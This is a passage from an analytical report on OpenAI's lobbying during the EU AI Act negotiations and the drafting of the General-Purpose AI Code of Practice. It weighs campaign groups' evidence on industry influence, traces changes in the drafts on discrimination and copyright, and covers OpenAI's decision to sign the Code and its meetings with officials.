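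OpenAI also asked for much the same as larger companies. Microsoft and Google both argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, not on those that build general-purpose systems. Uber complained that the draft treated all AI used in employment as high-risk, and Spotify and Snap also objected to the high-risk categories. Even if lobbying changed the text, OpenAI could have been responsible for only a small part of the change.

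European governments and start-ups also pressed for lighter rules, mostly after Parliament's vote in June 2023. France wanted to protect its young AI industry, especially Mistral AI, which had started only in May 2023. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and adviser to Mistral, helped organise an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, against the foundation-model rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", Fortune (2023) reported. This pressure cannot explain Parliament's position, but it could have affected the final deal.

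The adopted Act contains binding duties for general-purpose models, which the three governments had opposed. Events at OpenAI may have helped supporters of binding rules. When the company's board dismissed Altman that November, Benifei said the drama showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements". Before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that big tech companies had largely prevented the requirements it thought necessary for foundation models, and it feared that the rules would be weakened further or dropped entirely. The final rules were stricter than it had feared. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Act's approach as a significant shift towards proactive regulation.

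Whether the EU "watered down" the Act depends on which earlier text it is compared with. The Act regulates OpenAI's models less strictly than the amendments of April 2022 and March 2023 would have, but more strictly than the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which had no separate duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI had the least success with its most distinctive requests, the new misuse clause and the exemption for safety updates, and the most where other companies or MEPs wanted the same thing. It was probably part of a successful coalition, and there is little evidence that it changed the law on its own.

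## OpenAI's access and lobbying while the Code of Practice was drafted

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a provider of general-purpose models that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Providers that don't sign must still comply and show that their own methods are good enough. OpenAI therefore had reason to care about the Code's wording.

OpenAI had already signed up to the core commitments of the Commission's voluntary AI Pact on 25 September 2024, according to its *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024). It promised to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to work out as far as feasible which of its systems might count as high-risk, and to improve its staff's knowledge of AI. These commitments do not limit how a company builds or tests a model, whereas the Code was meant to.

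### Who wrote the Code

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, ran the process, but 13 independent experts who chaired four working groups wrote the text. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* assigned transparency and copyright to one group and the risks of the most capable models to the other three. After each draft, the chairs collected written comments and revised the text. Comments on the first draft were due by 28 November 2024, and a second draft followed in December. The third came out on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. The Act set a deadline of 2 May for the finished Code, but the Commission missed it by more than two months.

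According to the European Commission (2025), around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, including representatives of member states and observers from outside the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that over 1,000 expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The figures are compatible if the Commission was counting people as well as organisations.

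Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The reported invitation list included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and European companies such as Mistral AI. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half the list. The invitation doesn't prove that OpenAI attended, but the company says it took part in drawing up the Code. Its requests in the workshops are unknown. Other participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the promised minutes.

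### The April 2025 investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation on 30 April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text. Its main charge, as Kroet (2025) summarised it for Euronews, was that tech companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules. The two groups had interviewed participants, some anonymously, and obtained confidential lobby papers. The company papers they quote are from Google, Microsoft and Meta. They name OpenAI as a company invited to the workshops but attribute no position on the Code to it.

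The roughly 350 organisations outside the provider workshops included rights groups, academics, small businesses and large European companies. They attended working-group meetings and crowded plenaries, where they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool. Participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said nobody could unmute themselves or write in a chat. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. She said officials told participants at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

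Much of this account comes from people who were unhappy with the process, but the details are specific, and the Commission confirms that it held separate workshops for providers. Some participants had a better experience. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had contributed since September 2024 and welcomed the openness of the process in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

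Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Other stakeholders did outnumber developers by about ten to one, but Corporate Europe Observatory calls Google's reading superficial because developers had far more direct contact with the people writing the text. That criticism seems fair, although a simple contrast between industry and civil society would also be misleading, since many of the 350 were businesses.

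There was a decent case for giving providers extra time, because they know how they train and test their models, and a voluntary code is of little use if no major provider signs it. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the two groups that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accepts that providers had a special place in the drafting from the start, but objects that near the end a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, so the claim deserves some weight, but the article is an opinion piece and doesn't say whether OpenAI was among those companies. It also disputes that the Commission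 badly needed their signatures, since the Commission could have given the Code official status without them and companies that refused to sign would still have had to meet the Act's requirements.

The two campaign groups also objected to the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone and Intellera had business ties to large model providers or belonged to a group that did, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of the third contractor, the think tank CEPS. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. None of the ties the groups described were to OpenAI, although Microsoft was one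 of its main investors.

The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before they published, and they were still complaining of its silence in June, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The nearest thing to a public defence came from Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for the Code, who described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" when it appeared in July, according to the AI Data Analytics Network.

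### Discrimination and copyright

The investigation's best evidence of influence concerns two changes between the second and third drafts. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk that providers of the most capable models would have to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for it to become optional, and the third draft made that change. The third draft also softened copyright duties by requiring providers to make only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about datasets they got from others, instead of carrying out "due diligence" on them.

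The identical wording probably comes from a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google's German subsidiary filed on behalf of several unnamed model providers. The filing, Lobbyregister (2025), shows that the paper went to the German government on 25 February 2025, under a registration number that Lobbyregister's *Google Germany GmbH* (2025) identifies as Google's. The paper asks the chairs to drop discrimination from the list and says the copyright measures would "reverse" the burden of proof, a phrase that Corporate Europe Observatory also found in the Google and Microsoft papers. The text doesn't show whether OpenAI endorsed the joint paper, so none of its demands can safely be attributed to OpenAI.

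Before discrimination came off the list, the chairs had asked whether to remove it in their feedback form for the second draft, according to the paper. So they were considering the change before Google sent this paper to Berlin, though companies had also lobbied them on the first draft and may have prompted the question. The chairs gave a more general explanation of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, saying they had concentrated on simplifying the Code, clarifying it and adding essential details.

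Civil society organisations protested to Virkkunen that the third draft had made measures on fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary (5Rights Foundation, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). The US government pushed in the opposite direction in a letter to the Commission criticising the Code.

The final Code of July 2025 did not simply continue the trend of the third draft:

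| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Systemic risk that providers must assess | Optional | Not a mandatory risk category, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for further systemic risks |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain information | No separate measure |
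| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

Providers gained the most on third-party datasets, where the final Code dropped the duty. The final text was firmer than the third draft on infringing output. The Code also commits signatories not to get around paywalls and similar barriers, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The joint paper had proposed removing the measure on lawful access or reducing it to an encouragement. It had also questioned the need for a contact point for copyright complaints, which the final Code kept.

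Google thought the Code had moved toward its position during drafting. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it described the final version as closer to Europe's "innovation and economic goals" than the initial version, but it still worried that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

### OpenAI's decision to sign

On 11 July, a day after the Commission published the Code, an OpenAI spokesman was still saying that the company was examining it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. OpenAI announced the same day that it would sign. It was the second leading AI company to do so, after Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and OpenAI says it was the first American one. Its one condition was that the AI Board, where member states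 are represented, approve the current version.

OpenAI's announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, gives two main reasons for signing. It says that signing showed the company's commitment to providing Europeans with "capable, accessible, and secure AI models", and that the Code reinforced safety measures OpenAI already had, such as the Preparedness Framework, which is its procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, and the system cards it publishes with major models. If the Code largely matched OpenAI's existing practice, signing would have required less work from it than from a company starting from scratch. In its updated primer, OpenAI adds that it will use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

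The clearest statement of what OpenAI had been asking for is in the same announcement, where the company wrote that it had "advocated for greater simplification and harmonization" to help European start-ups and smaller businesses. This position flatters OpenAI by presenting it as speaking for others. It is also broad, and doesn't specify what the company wanted on discrimination, copyright or outside testing. Much of the rest of the announcement is a sales pitch to governments, covering data centres, ChatGPT in schools and national funds for AI start-ups.

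Soon after signing the Code, OpenAI, which had pressed for simpler rules in Europe, cited it as a reason for California not to add more rules of its own. In an August 2025 letter to the state's governor, quoted by PYMNTS, OpenAI argued that California should avoid duplicating the rules of "similar democratic regimes" and pointed out that the Code already had requirements like many of those under discussion in the state.

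### Contacts with the Commission and national governments

Only one of OpenAI's documented contacts from this period was a bilateral meeting with the Commission, and it was not about the Code.

| Date | Whom OpenAI met | Reported subject |
|---|---|---|
| **On the Code** | | |
| During the drafting, 2024–25 | Chairs of the working groups, at workshops to which it was invited | Code of Practice |
| **Other subjects** | | |
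| September 2024 | Irish enterprise department officials, at a dinner in Galway | OpenAI's technology and Irish enforcement of the AI Act |
| First week of October 2024 | Irish enterprise department | The same |
| 24 September 2025 | Office of Commissioner Teresa Ribera | Competition policy and the Digital Markets Act |

The table is probably incomplete. Far more officials have had to publish their meetings since January 2025, and their lists are the obvious place to look for missing meetings, including any on the Code.

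Ribera is the Commissioner in charge of competition policy. According to the minutes, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets*, OpenAI described the difficulty of competing with "entrenched companies" in markets from cloud computing to apps. It asked regulators for "timely action" to stop large platforms from locking in customers, and said that access to key data was essential. The minutes do not name any rivals, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025), citing an unnamed person, identified the companies as Google, Microsoft and Apple. OpenAI did not make a formal antitrust complaint at the meeting.

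OpenAI replied that its arguments matched its public statements on competition, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags competition concerns to EU regulators* (2025). It had published a post that August accusing Google of dictating access to data. The Commission did not comment. heise's *OpenAI sees itself at a competitive disadvantage* noted that OpenAI was also trying to keep users on its platform, for example by letting them shop inside ChatGPT.

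During the AI Act negotiations, OpenAI had wanted much the same things as Google and Microsoft. On competition policy, however, it wanted regulators to act against large platforms, probably including those two companies, so its meetings can't all be counted as part of a single "Big Tech" campaign for weaker rules.

National governments also mattered for the Code because their representatives sit on the AI Board. The Irish contacts came at the very start of the drafting, a few weeks before a general election. The Currency describes them as a "charm offensive", but its account does not connect them with the Code.

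OpenAI's December 2025 entry in Germany's Bundestag Lobbyregister gave the AI Act as its only specific lobbying subject, with the aim of "innovative and competitive" regulation. By August 2026, the register also listed a campaign for a German AI safety institute. In October 2025 the consultancy GC Germany still named OpenAI as a client, but OpenAI's entry five weeks later said that it lobbied only through its own staff. Those staff included Philipp Mühl, whom GC Germany had listed as working on the assignment. Perhaps the contract had ended and Mühl had changed employers.

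### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act and data protection rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared it with the positions of large tech companies and their associations, and concluded that the Commission had adopted key lobbying messages from Google, Microsoft and Meta. They did not attribute any of these messages to OpenAI.

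In its July announcement about the Code, OpenAI had called for simpler compliance and asked the EU to assess how its rules affected the availability of training data. Both requests are broadly in line with the Omnibus, but OpenAI made them four months before the proposal, and they are not evidence that it lobbied for the package.
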